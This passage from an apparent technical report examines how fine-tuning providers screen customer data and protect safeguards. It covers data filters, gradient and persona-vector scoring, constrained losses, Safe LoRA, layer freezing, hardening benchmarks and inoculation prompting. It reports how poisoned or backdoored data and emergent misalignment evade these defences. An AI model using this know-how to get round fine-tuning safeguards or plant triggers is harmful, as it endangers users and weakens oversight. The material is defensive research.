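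The argument doesn't work for attacks on other people's models. Someone who wants a bank's assistant to mislead the bank's customers needs access to those customers and their trust, which downloading and altering a different model doesn't provide. A successful attack on the assistant would be just as valuable even if every open-weight model were better than the bank's. Open-weight models also make this kind of attack easier in one respect, because they have made it normal to build a product on a checkpoint from a stranger.

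How a model is hosted affects how many people it can harm and for how long. A poisoned model on a popular service can reach more people in a day than most downloaded checkpoints ever will, but once the provider learns of the problem, it can withdraw the model for everyone at once. When a public site removes a poisoned checkpoint, copies that people have already downloaded keep working, as do any adapters and merged models made from them.

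## Whether a provider can recognize dangerous training data

Providers of hosted services can inspect every training file before training begins, including files that an outsider has poisoned without the customer's knowledge. They can look for harmful content in each example, judge the file's apparent purpose, or estimate how training on the examples would change the model. Microsoft and OpenAI mainly describe checks on content, which should catch most openly harmful files. Files that look like ordinary business data are much harder to catch. Estimating the effect of training looks most promising for these files, but researchers have tried it mostly on small open-weight models.

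### What providers check now

When a file fails Microsoft's scan or a finished model fails its safety test, Microsoft names the kinds of harm it found, suggests that the customer review the data and resubmit, and doesn't charge for the job. It doesn't store the training data for these evaluations, and the only result it keeps is whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects customers' privacy, but presumably makes it harder to compare a suspicious file with earlier ones.

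Language models also help Microsoft review how customers use their models. Microsoft's software looks for signs of abuse in prompts and answers. When it finds some, language models review a sample, and authorized employees may read flagged material. Approved customers can opt out of human review, though automated review may continue. Microsoft may restrict or suspend an account if it detects abuse.

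OpenAI's rule for images is much blunter. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company scans images before training and removes any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines). OpenAI therefore doesn't have to judge individual photographs of people, but it excludes many legitimate ones.

When OpenAI rejects a text file, it tells the customer that too many examples violate its usage policies, or that the file attempts to create outputs that do. A customer quotes this message in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The wording suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples and also considers the purpose of the file, though it doesn't explain how. Harmful prompts and outputs are also among the common reasons for a warning to the account, according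 to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*

OpenAI's checks on uploads will soon matter much less because it is closing its fine-tuning service. It plans to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, including fine-tuned copies, on January 14, 2027. Microsoft's checks will matter for longer, since it was still expanding its service in April 2026, with more regions for training o4-mini and new automatic graders for reinforcement fine-tuning (Microsoft, 2026).

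### Harmful content in single examples

A content classifier estimates how likely a text is to belong to a category such as hate or violence. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes one based on GPT-4o that handles both text and images. Whoever uses a classifier has to pick a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

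Two classifiers can disagree about the same file. The customer who quoted OpenAI's message had run every training example through OpenAI's public classifier, which flagged none of them. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) reports a similar experience at Microsoft, whose scan found violence in a file for GPT-4o. So an honest customer can't rely on the public tool to predict whether a file will pass.

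Content filters can also miss harmful material. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, tested two openly available filters, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, and found that both blocked far less harmful material when it was embedded in otherwise ordinary examples. Some dangerous files, such as those made up of obsolete bird names or three-digit numbers, contain no harmful content at all, and a filter that rejected them would also reject too much harmless data to be useful.

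### The apparent purpose of a whole file

A reviewer who reads all the examples together can notice a pattern that no single example reveals, such as a persona with no obvious business use. Knowing what the model is for can also help a reviewer recognize that a file is harmless. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic describes a rejected file for training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. Some of the examples contained crude language, and the same task had previously been accepted for GPT-3.5. A reviewer who knew the model's purpose would expect the crude language, since a model has to see political arguments to learn to classify them.

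In a test by Yoon and colleagues, strong language models used as auditors caught several contrived datasets that a content filter missed, but they almost never flagged data that resembled an ordinary customer's request. More capable auditors may not do much better on such data, because an honest business could have uploaded the same file. The published detection rates cover only data built to weaken safeguards, so they don't measure how many honest customers the auditors would wrongly flag.

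### What training on an example would do

A provider has less need to judge intent if it can predict the effect of the data. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) ranks harmless-looking examples by how likely they are to weaken a model's refusals, and suggests that such a ranking could help identify which data made a model less safe.

The calculation starts from the gradient of the loss. Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss on an example $z$, and let $g(z)$ be its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. Training on $z$ moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, in the opposite direction. The loss on some other example $z'$ then changes by approximately

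$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta\, g(z) \cdot g(z').$$

If the loss gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point in similar directions, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$. If $z'$ is a dangerous request paired with an answer that fulfils it, the model becomes more likely to give that answer, even if $z$ is innocent.

He and colleagues took ten dangerous requests and paired each with a harmful answer and with a safe one. They averaged the gradients for the harmful answers, $g_{\text{harm}}$, and for the safe ones, $g_{\text{safe}}$, and scored each candidate example by

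$$s(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

An example with a high score should push the model toward the harmful answers and away from the safe ones. The researchers normalized the gradients because the ranking otherwise favoured short examples. As an alternative, they ranked examples by how closely the model's activations at the end of each example's answer resembled those at the end of a harmful answer.

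They applied both rankings to Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions, after removing examples with openly harmful content. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples and gave it 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers to which GPT-3.5 gave the top score for harm, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
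| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 ranked highest by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 ranked highest by activations | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 ranked lowest by gradient | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Whole collection | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The original model scored zero, and training it on 100 openly harmful examples raised its score to 65.8 percent. Training on the highest-ranked Alpaca examples therefore did about as much damage as training on openly harmful ones, and more than training on the full Alpaca dataset.

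A provider that filters data by score would keep the lowest-ranked examples, so their effect matters as much as that of the highest-ranked. In Alpaca, the lowest-ranked examples did much less damage than random ones, so this filter might make a file safer. In Dolly they did more, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The comparison with safe answers was also essential. When He and colleagues scored examples only by their similarity to harmful ones, the lowest-ranked Dolly examples produced a rate of 47.9 percent and the highest-ranked only 4.9 percent, so a filter based on that score would have removed the safer data.

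A provider might be able to save money by computing the scores with a small model. The examples that the 7-billion-weight Llama ranked highest also made a 13-billion-weight version more harmful. But the formula describes only a single small step at the start of training. It also scores each example by itself, although an example's effect can depend on the data around it. High scores went disproportionately to certain ordinary formats and subjects, so a strict filter would especially burden honest firms whose data share them.

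Yoon and colleagues later used this gradient measure to compare update directions in Llama-3.1 8B, and showed that preference training pushed the model away from refusals. The measure thus detected a danger in the kind of data that the auditors had almost never flagged. However, Yoon and colleagues analyzed only one attack and did not test a screening system with a cut-off and a supply of benign files.

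A high score is evidence that the training will weaken the model, but it is little evidence of the customer's motives, so it justifies warning the customer or adding safety training more than suspending the account. Persona vectors, which track character traits in a model's activations, can similarly flag data that is likely to change the model's character.

### Screening the parts of an example

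A provider doesn't have to reject a whole example when only part of it is harmful. In June 2026, An and colleagues published a method that checks each token in the customer's data during supervised fine-tuning and reduces the influence of suspicious ones on the model. It compares the original safe model with a copy deliberately trained to be unsafe. Both assign similar probabilities to harmless text, so the method treats a token as harmful if the unsafe copy assigns it a much higher probability than the safe model does.

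With the settings in the main experiments, a token's influence on the training is roughly

$$w = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{2\,p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{safe}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{safe}}$ and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the probabilities from the two reference models. If both give a token a probability of 0.5, then $w$ is 1 and the model learns from it normally. If the safe model gives it 0.01 and the unsafe one 0.5, $w$ is about 0.04, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

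An and colleagues compared their method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and two existing defences. Lisa mixes in safety examples, while Qi and colleagues' method limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of an answer. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for data with harmful material inside ordinary examples. Each figure is an average calculated from the published results for three datasets.

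| Model | Ordinary training | Lisa | Limit on first tokens | Two reference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52.4 | 37.2 | 39.0 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 53.9 | 58.2 | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 80.4 | 69.1 | 61.7 | 45.5 |

The new method had the lowest rate for every model and dataset, but the rates ranged from 1.3 to 75.4 percent, so a provider couldn't rely on it alone. It worked much better when the harmful examples stood alone, with rates from 1.8 to 17.0 percent. Protecting the first tokens probably helps less with mixed examples because harmful text can appear anywhere in the answer.

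Backdoors were harder to suppress. With ordinary training, two of the models complied with 71.3 to 91.2 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present. The new method cut this to between 19.6 and 49.1 percent.

The new method also gave honest customers some protection. Training on harmless conversation summaries raised Llama's harmful compliance to 22.1 percent with the ordinary method and to 2.1 percent with the new one. Qwen and Gemma still had rates of about 14 percent with the new method.

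The extra computing takes little time. On four H200 graphics processors, An and colleagues trained the unsafe copy of Qwen in 62 seconds and processed about 8,000 customer examples in another 52. Performance on the customer's intended task fell slightly in seven of the nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.1 points. A provider also has to collect unsafe examples and keep a deliberately unsafe model secure. An and colleagues used 2,500 unsafe examples, though 500 worked nearly as well in one test. If the examples leave out some kind of harm, the unsafe copy may not differ enough from the safe model to reveal it.

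### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate check can flag more honest training jobs than malicious ones if attackers are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 50 are malicious, and its check flags 90 percent of the malicious jobs and 2 percent of the honest ones. It will miss 5 malicious jobs and flag the other 45, along with 199 honest ones, so only 45 of the 244 flags, or 18 percent, will be correct.

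These numbers are invented, but in this example the share of correct flags depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. To make half of the flags correct without catching fewer attackers, the provider would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.45 percent. Catching all 50 attackers with the false-alarm rate still at 2 percent would raise the share of correct flags to only 20 percent.

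A second check on the 244 flagged jobs would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 40 of the 45 malicious jobs and four of the 199 honest ones, so about nine in ten of its flags would be correct. In practice, a second reviewer is more likely to misjudge a file that the first misjudged. For example, two content classifiers could easily flag the political-discourse file for the same reason.

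If malicious files look just like honest ones, the check will flag both at the same rate. At 2 percent, it would flag one of the 50 malicious jobs and 199 honest ones. Further review based on the same appearance would not help.

### The cost to honest customers

A false alarm can be expensive. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer reports spending $500 on training for a specialized programming language, after which OpenAI flagged the result for harassment. The customer says OpenAI had wrongly flagged several earlier jobs too, but those had cost only about $5 each. Microsoft does not charge for failed jobs, which removes this cost but not the delay.

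An unchanged file can also fail after passing earlier. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described repeating a job with the same data and settings. The new model failed OpenAI's safety tests, although the earlier one had passed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. For a business that has to retrain its model regularly, this unpredictability may be worse than a strict rule it can plan around.

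Detailed error messages would help these customers, but would also help attackers learn what the check looks for. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, an apparent OpenAI employee says the company at first kept its messages vague to prevent abuse, and acknowledges that the moderation systems sometimes block images by mistake. A confidential appeal to a human reviewer would be a reasonable compromise, but the customer in *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, who wanted to build a therapy assistant, could find no way to appeal.

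These individual complaints can't be used to estimate how often false alarms occur, because customers have little reason to post about jobs that went smoothly. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains that the company's moderation may flag safe text so that it misses harmful text less often. The article is about the Playground, a website for trying out models, but a filter on training files involves the same tradeoff.

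### Why tiny files are hard to judge

Ten examples give a reviewer very little evidence of a customer's purpose. An odd feature that appears in six of them may be a warning sign or a quirk of one firm's work. With a longer file, the reviewer can see whether the pattern continues.

Suppose a suspicious feature appears in 30 percent of honest customers' examples and 60 percent of attackers' examples, independently from one example to the next. The provider flags a file of ten examples if at least five have the feature, and a file of 100 if at least 45 do.

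| Examples in each file | Malicious files flagged | Honest files flagged | Correct flags if 50 of 10,000 jobs are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 15% | 3% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% | About 80% |

A clue that is nearly useless in a file of ten examples works very well in a file of 100. The difference would be smaller in real files, because one customer's examples tend to resemble one another and the later ones add less information. Still, reviewers have far weaker evidence when a provider accepts ten examples than when it requires 100. Reinforcement fine-tuning can give reviewers even less evidence, since the single prompt in Russinovich and colleagues' experiment had no sample answer.

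A provider could raise the minimum number of examples, but that would exclude customers who have only ten good ones. File size matters less when the provider predicts the effect of the data, because the gradient of even one example can be informative. The provider can also run a more thorough calculation on ten examples than on 100,000.

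## Whether training can be made to preserve safeguards

A provider that can't tell whether ten examples are dangerous can still control how a model learns from them by adding its own data, changing the loss, keeping some weights fixed or stopping early. These defences work fairly well when an honest customer's file contains a few bad examples, but much less well when a customer fills the file with harmful ones, especially if that customer knows which defence to expect.

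### Safety examples in the mix

The simplest defence is to add examples of good behaviour to the customer's file. A provider might train on 1,000 customer examples together with 50 dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal. If the customer's data makes the model less likely to refuse those requests, the loss on the added examples rises, and training adjusts the model back towards refusing. Lisa, a method by Huang, Hu and colleagues, alternates between stretches of training on safety examples and on the customer's data, and penalizes the model for moving far from its state at the end of the previous stretch. The provider needs safety examples that resemble the harm it wants to prevent, and training time increases in proportion to the number it adds.

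*SafeTuneBed* (2025) compared Lisa with ordinary LoRA training and with Vaccine, which prepares the model before the customer's training. When 30 percent of the examples in one dataset were harmful, Lisa kept the attack success rate to 18.6 percent, while the other two reached 38.5 percent. With harmless files, however, Lisa's rate rose as high as 39 percent, while the others stayed between 12 and 25 percent. Applying Lisa to every job might therefore make some honest customers' models less safe than ordinary training would. Lisa also gave only partial protection in An and colleagues' tests on harmful material inside ordinary examples.

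### Holding the first tokens in place

Since safety training in some models mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, Qi and colleagues designed a loss that makes those tokens hard to change. The provider keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains the new one on

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\, \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

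The notation is the same as for direct preference optimization (DPO), except that each token $y_t$ has its own constant $\beta_t$. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, where the loss multiplies each token's ordinary training signal by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability before training. At the start $r_t$ is 1, so $w_t$ is 1 and the model learns normally. Once a token has become ten times as likely, $w_t$ is 0.89 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1, but only 0.02 if $\beta_t$ is 2. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The model can therefore learn new content freely, but it soon stops learning new ways to begin its answers.

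The table gives harmful compliance in percent after ordinary training and after training with the constrained loss.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 → 4.6 | 81.6 → 1.9 |
| Identity-changing examples | 79.5 → 8.1 | 83.6 → 9.1 |
| Backdoor, with the trigger present | 90.9 → 10.9 | 82.3 → 1.9 |
| Conversation summaries (harmless) | 23.4 → 3.2 | 2.0 → 2.4 |

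Customers would lose little performance on most tasks. Llama's score on database queries fell from 99.1 to 98.5, and its score on summaries fell from 51.7 to 50.1. The largest loss was in school mathematics, where Llama's accuracy fell from 41.7 to 37.4 percent, though Gemma's did not fall.

These results come from the loss's designers, and independent tests have been less favourable. The method did much worse in An and colleagues' tests, where an answer could start innocently and turn harmful later. Because $\beta_t$ is only 0.1 after the fifth token, the loss does little to prevent a model from learning such answers. *Safety Anchor* (2026) still uses the method as a state-of-the-art baseline.

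### Restricting which weights change

A provider can also restrict the weights directly. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats the difference between a model's weights after and before its developer's instruction and safety training, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, as the direction of safety. The customer's LoRA adapter trains as usual and produces an update $\Delta W$ for each layer. The method then projects each update onto the safety direction using a matrix $C$ calculated from $V$. If the cosine similarity between the projected update $C\,\Delta W$ and the original is below a threshold $\tau$, the method replaces the original with the projection. Otherwise it keeps the original update.

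An example with only two weights shows what this does. Suppose safety training moved the weights in the direction $v = (1, 1)$, and the customer's training moves them by $u = (3, -1)$. The projection is

$$p = \frac{u \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v = \frac{3 - 1}{2}\,(1, 1) = (1, 1).$$

The similarity between $u$ and $p$ is 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA would replace $(3, -1)$ with $(1, 1)$. An update of $(3, 2)$ has a similarity of 0.98 to its projection and would stay as it is.

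In this example, Safe LoRA would leave an update of $(-3, -2)$ unchanged even though it directly reverses the safety training, because its similarity to its own projection is also 0.98. The same problem occurs with whole matrices, since reversing an update also reverses its projection and leaves their similarity the same. Replacing $(3, -1)$ with $(1, 1)$ also cuts the length of the update from 3.2 to 1.4, so some of the protection may come from changing the weights less.

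Hsu and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-Chat, after training on 100 harmful examples, scored 1.055 on a scale where 1 is harmless and 5 is most harmful. To balance safety and usefulness well, they needed to project about 11 percent of the layers in that model and up to 35 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Safe LoRA needs no extra data or training, but it needs the weights from before and after safety training, which a provider has for its own models. It also needs a suitable threshold, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 when using Safe LoRA for comparison.

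Later comparisons are mixed. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), Safe LoRA had an average harmfulness score of 17.6 over three ordinary tasks, compared with 30.0 for one version of Lisa, at almost the same accuracy. On the mathematics task, however, both had harmfulness scores of about 35. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a projection modelled on Safe LoRA with shrinking the update by a matching amount. The projection protected better against ordinary harmful training, but not against two attacks adapted to evade a defence.

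Lee and colleagues also tested whether freezing the layers most important to refusal would protect it. They trained six open-weight models on harmful examples and found the depth at which restoring the original activations brought refusals back. They then froze every layer up to that depth (18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) and repeated the training. After 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 92 to 96 percent before training, and the other five models did about as badly. The training instead suppressed refusals through the unfrozen layers.

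The freeze was useful when there were fewer harmful examples. Llama kept refusing harmful requests after training on ten of them, but by 25 it had largely stopped. When 5 percent of a customer's file was harmful, the frozen model learned its task and still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests. When 15 percent was harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects against slight, accidental contamination of a customer's data, but not against anyone who can choose how much of the data is harmful.

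*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found similar results for SaLoRA, which keeps updates out of the directions related to safety, whereas Safe LoRA keeps only the part of an update that lies along them. After harmless training, a small Llama model refused 99 percent of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95 percent with an ordinary adapter. But when 5 percent of the training file was harmful, SaLoRA only lowered attack success from 94–96 percent to 84–88 percent.

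### Simulating the attack in advance

Hardening takes place before the customer arrives. The developer simulates harmful training and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack does less damage. Booster, a later method from the group behind Vaccine and Lisa, adds a penalty to safety training:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\bigl[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta - \alpha g)\bigr].$$

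The second term is the loss on harmful answers, $L_{\text{harm}}$, minus the same loss after one small simulated attack step of size $\alpha$ in the direction $g$ that teaches those answers fastest. Minimizing this difference leads to weights from which harmful training makes slow progress, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of this term. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates longer attacks. It trains a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how well the copy's safeguards held, and changes the original so that the next attack will be less effective. It also trains on ordinary data to preserve the model's abilities.

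*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of hardening. It applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with up to about 8 billion weights. Five of the models were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had published. Two of the attacks trained the models on harmless data, six trained them on harmful data, and one changed their internal representations directly. The researchers tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 1. To exclude attacks that broke the model, they considered only settings that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, by no more than a tenth.

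All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 under its worst attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR did best among the hardened versions, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But even before an attack, its MMLU-Pro score was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, partly because it often ignored the required answer format. CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless content differently, preserved the model's abilities but made almost no difference against attacks that used harmful data. It helped against attacks that used harmless data, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

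The researchers also applied seven hardening methods themselves to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Four of the methods, including Booster, scored within 0.04 of the undefended average on both instruction-tuned models. T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1 and still left them harmful after an attack. CTRL's poor results may be due to the data or settings, since ordinary training on the same data did similar damage.

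Some methods did better against a weaker attack of at most 64 updates on a file that was 2 percent harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings for this attack, Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned models still scored at least 0.82. This difference between attacks may explain why developers' claims have held up poorly in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often reported resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

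TamperBench assumes that the attacker has the weights, so it can't test defences that only work when a provider runs the training. Its results show that a provider shouldn't rely on hardening alone, but not that the constrained loss or added safety examples would fail in a hosted service.

### Protecting a model's character

Two methods try to stop narrow training from making a model harmful in general, both by supplying the bad behaviour during training. In inoculation prompting, the provider adds standing instructions to every training example, telling the model to behave badly in the way the data does, and removes them when training ends. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which helped introduce the method, the instructions work by eliciting the bad behaviour. A model told to misbehave already gives the bad answers a higher probability, so training changes its character less.

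Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, do something similar to the activations. The provider has the model answer a set of questions twice, once with instructions to be evil, for example, and once with instructions to be helpful. It averages the activations over each set of answers at some layer and takes the difference,

$$e = \mu_{\text{evil}} - \mu_{\text{helpful}}.$$

During the customer's training, the software adds this vector to the activations at that layer, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha e$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. It stops adding the vector when training ends. Suppose fitting the data requires an evil trait of strength 5 and the vector supplies all 5. Training then doesn't need to change the weights to produce the trait, so the trait disappears when the vector is removed. If the data is harmless, training has to change the weights by the equivalent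 of −5 to cancel the vector, which leaves the model shifted away from the trait once the vector is gone. This simplified picture suggests why steering can also affect honest customers.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared both methods with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty on changes in the model's predictions, and with adding ordinary harmless examples amounting to 5 percent of the file. They also tried choosing those examples carefully. They scored each candidate by

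$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{ok}}}{L_{\text{ok}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $L_{\text{ok}}$ is its loss in the original model, $L_{\text{mis}}$ is its average loss in several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means that misaligned models find a good answer unusually improbable, so training on it should counteract misalignment. The researchers removed refusals from the selection because too many of them led the model to give incoherent answers.

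The table averages their results, in percent. The first three columns come from training Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. The last two show how much worse training works for honest customers. The first of these uses algebra in which symbols such as plus and minus have new meanings, and the second uses reinforcement fine-tuning of a smaller model on school mathematics.

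| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers | Bad answers in the trained subject | Algebra with new symbols | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34 | 91 |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 34 | 91 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 36 | – |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35 | 38 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 36 | 91 |
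| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 88 |

Kaczér and colleagues recommend the selected examples, which nearly eliminated general misalignment without interfering with any task they tried. The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the new algebra, but did not interfere with learning to answer questions in Faroese. The persona vector did not prevent learning in supervised training, but in reinforcement fine-tuning it lowered mathematics scores well below the model's original 66 percent. In reinforcement fine-tuning the model learns from its own answers, and an evil model probably writes few good ones. The inoculation prompt did better in a version of the model with 32 billion weights.

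None of the defences requires much computation. The KL penalty and the inoculation prompt add almost none to training, and calculating a persona vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Selecting the examples requires scoring the whole collection once, and including them then lengthens each training job by about 5 percent.

Kaczér and colleagues count it in a method's favour if the model still learns the narrow bad behaviour, because this shows that the defence doesn't interfere with the customer's training. For a provider, this is also a drawback, because a model that gives dangerous advice only about medicine is still dangerous to patients. The selected examples did nothing to reduce that danger. Most of the scores come from single training runs.

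In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how steering with persona vectors affects refusals. They trained three models on data that encouraged either flattery or made-up facts, and steered with the matching vector. Steering reduced flattery from at least 89 percent to between 28 and 76 percent, depending on the model. Made-up facts stayed at 70 percent or higher, but attack success on HarmBench was between 4 and 22 percent with steering, compared with 61 to 91 percent without it. Steering against flattery had small effects on refusals that varied with the test. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on unsafe prompts from XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent, while HarmBench results did not change. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a provider that checked only those would have missed both the drop in attack success and the rise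 in unsafe compliance.

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to flag data before training. For each request in a file, they compared the activations for the file's answer with those for the answer the model would have written itself, and measured the difference along the vector:

$$d = \frac{(h_{\text{file}} - h_{\text{own}}) \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert}.$$

A high average suggests that training will strengthen the trait, and individual examples with high values should be checked. This method can catch text that a content filter would let through, because it measures how far the text departs from the model's usual responses. But the provider has to generate an answer to every request and needs a vector for each trait in advance. A vector for evil, for example, would probably not flag the obsolete bird names that gave GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona.

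### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) applied inoculation to the 90 innocuous facts that together point to a particular dictator. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave the dictator's name as its own in 31 percent of answers when the original trigger was present. With inoculation, seven of ten trained models did so at most 1 percent of the time when they had no standing instructions. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100 percent, far above the 31 percent without inoculation.

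Other instructions could also bring the persona back, including some with a similar meaning to the inoculation prompt, some that only shared a few words with it, and some that told the model to do the opposite. The effect varied widely between models, from 0 to 90 percent for one harmless instruction. It also depended heavily on the wording of the inoculation prompt. A differently worded prompt suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar instructions revived it. In a separate experiment with insecure code, even instructions to be truthful made inoculated models, but not the original model, give misaligned answers.

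This is probably because the model learns when to misbehave. During training the bad behaviour always appears alongside the prompt, so the model can connect the two, much as clean data can teach it to rely on a trigger. The security-course control from the original insecure-code experiment has the same flaw. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but 7.1 percent when they presented the questions as material for a class.

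Mixing in good data can hide misalignment in the same way. When 20 percent of a file was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When standing instructions asked for answers in a code-like format, 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned, as were 31.2 percent of GPT-4.1's. The low rates for added examples in Kaczér and colleagues' table therefore don't rule out misbehaviour in contexts that resemble the customer's bad data.

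Inoculation has worked better in other conditions. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that it reduced misalignment from reward hacking in reinforcement learning by 75 to 90 percent and reported that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. In that setting the model learns from answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false trivia answers. Restoring the prompt then produced misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers, and similar or opposite prompts had no effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1 the rate was 18.4 percent without reasoning and 3.1 percent with it, although it was only 6.3 percent in a version with the reasoning removed.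 A customer's file is usually the less favourable case, because it contains answers by people or other models and no reasoning.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried an invented word in place of an ordinary prompt, but every related cue it tested still increased misalignment. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, had more success with an adapter. They trained a LoRA adapter on the bad behaviour alone, kept it attached and frozen while a second adapter learned from the customer's data, then removed the first. The simplest version left fewer and much weaker accidental triggers than a prompt did. It also worked where prompting fails, for example when a safety-trained model refuses an instruction to produce hate speech. However, it suppressed some of what the customer wanted the model to learn, and versions that suppressed less left more triggers.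 Averaged over nine tests, the adapters offered the best trade-offs and the KL penalty the worst, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

Providers also need to know which prompts to test. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests comparing the model's internal states across prompts, because their similarity helps predict which prompts bring the behaviour back. This should help a provider find accidental triggers, but it won't stop a malicious customer, who normally writes the model's standing instructions and can try as many versions as the service allows. Inoculation is therefore better suited to honest mistakes than to deliberate attacks.

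### Limits on examples, step size and passes

A provider can also limit how much training a customer may buy. If each update uses a step size $\eta$ and the software caps the length of the gradient at $G$, then $N$ updates of plain gradient descent can move the weights by at most

$$\lVert \theta_N - \theta_0 \rVert \le \eta\, N\, G.$$

The number of updates depends on the number of examples and the number of passes over them, so a provider can lower the maximum distance by using a smaller step size, fewer examples, or fewer passes. Halving the step size or the number of passes halves the maximum distance.

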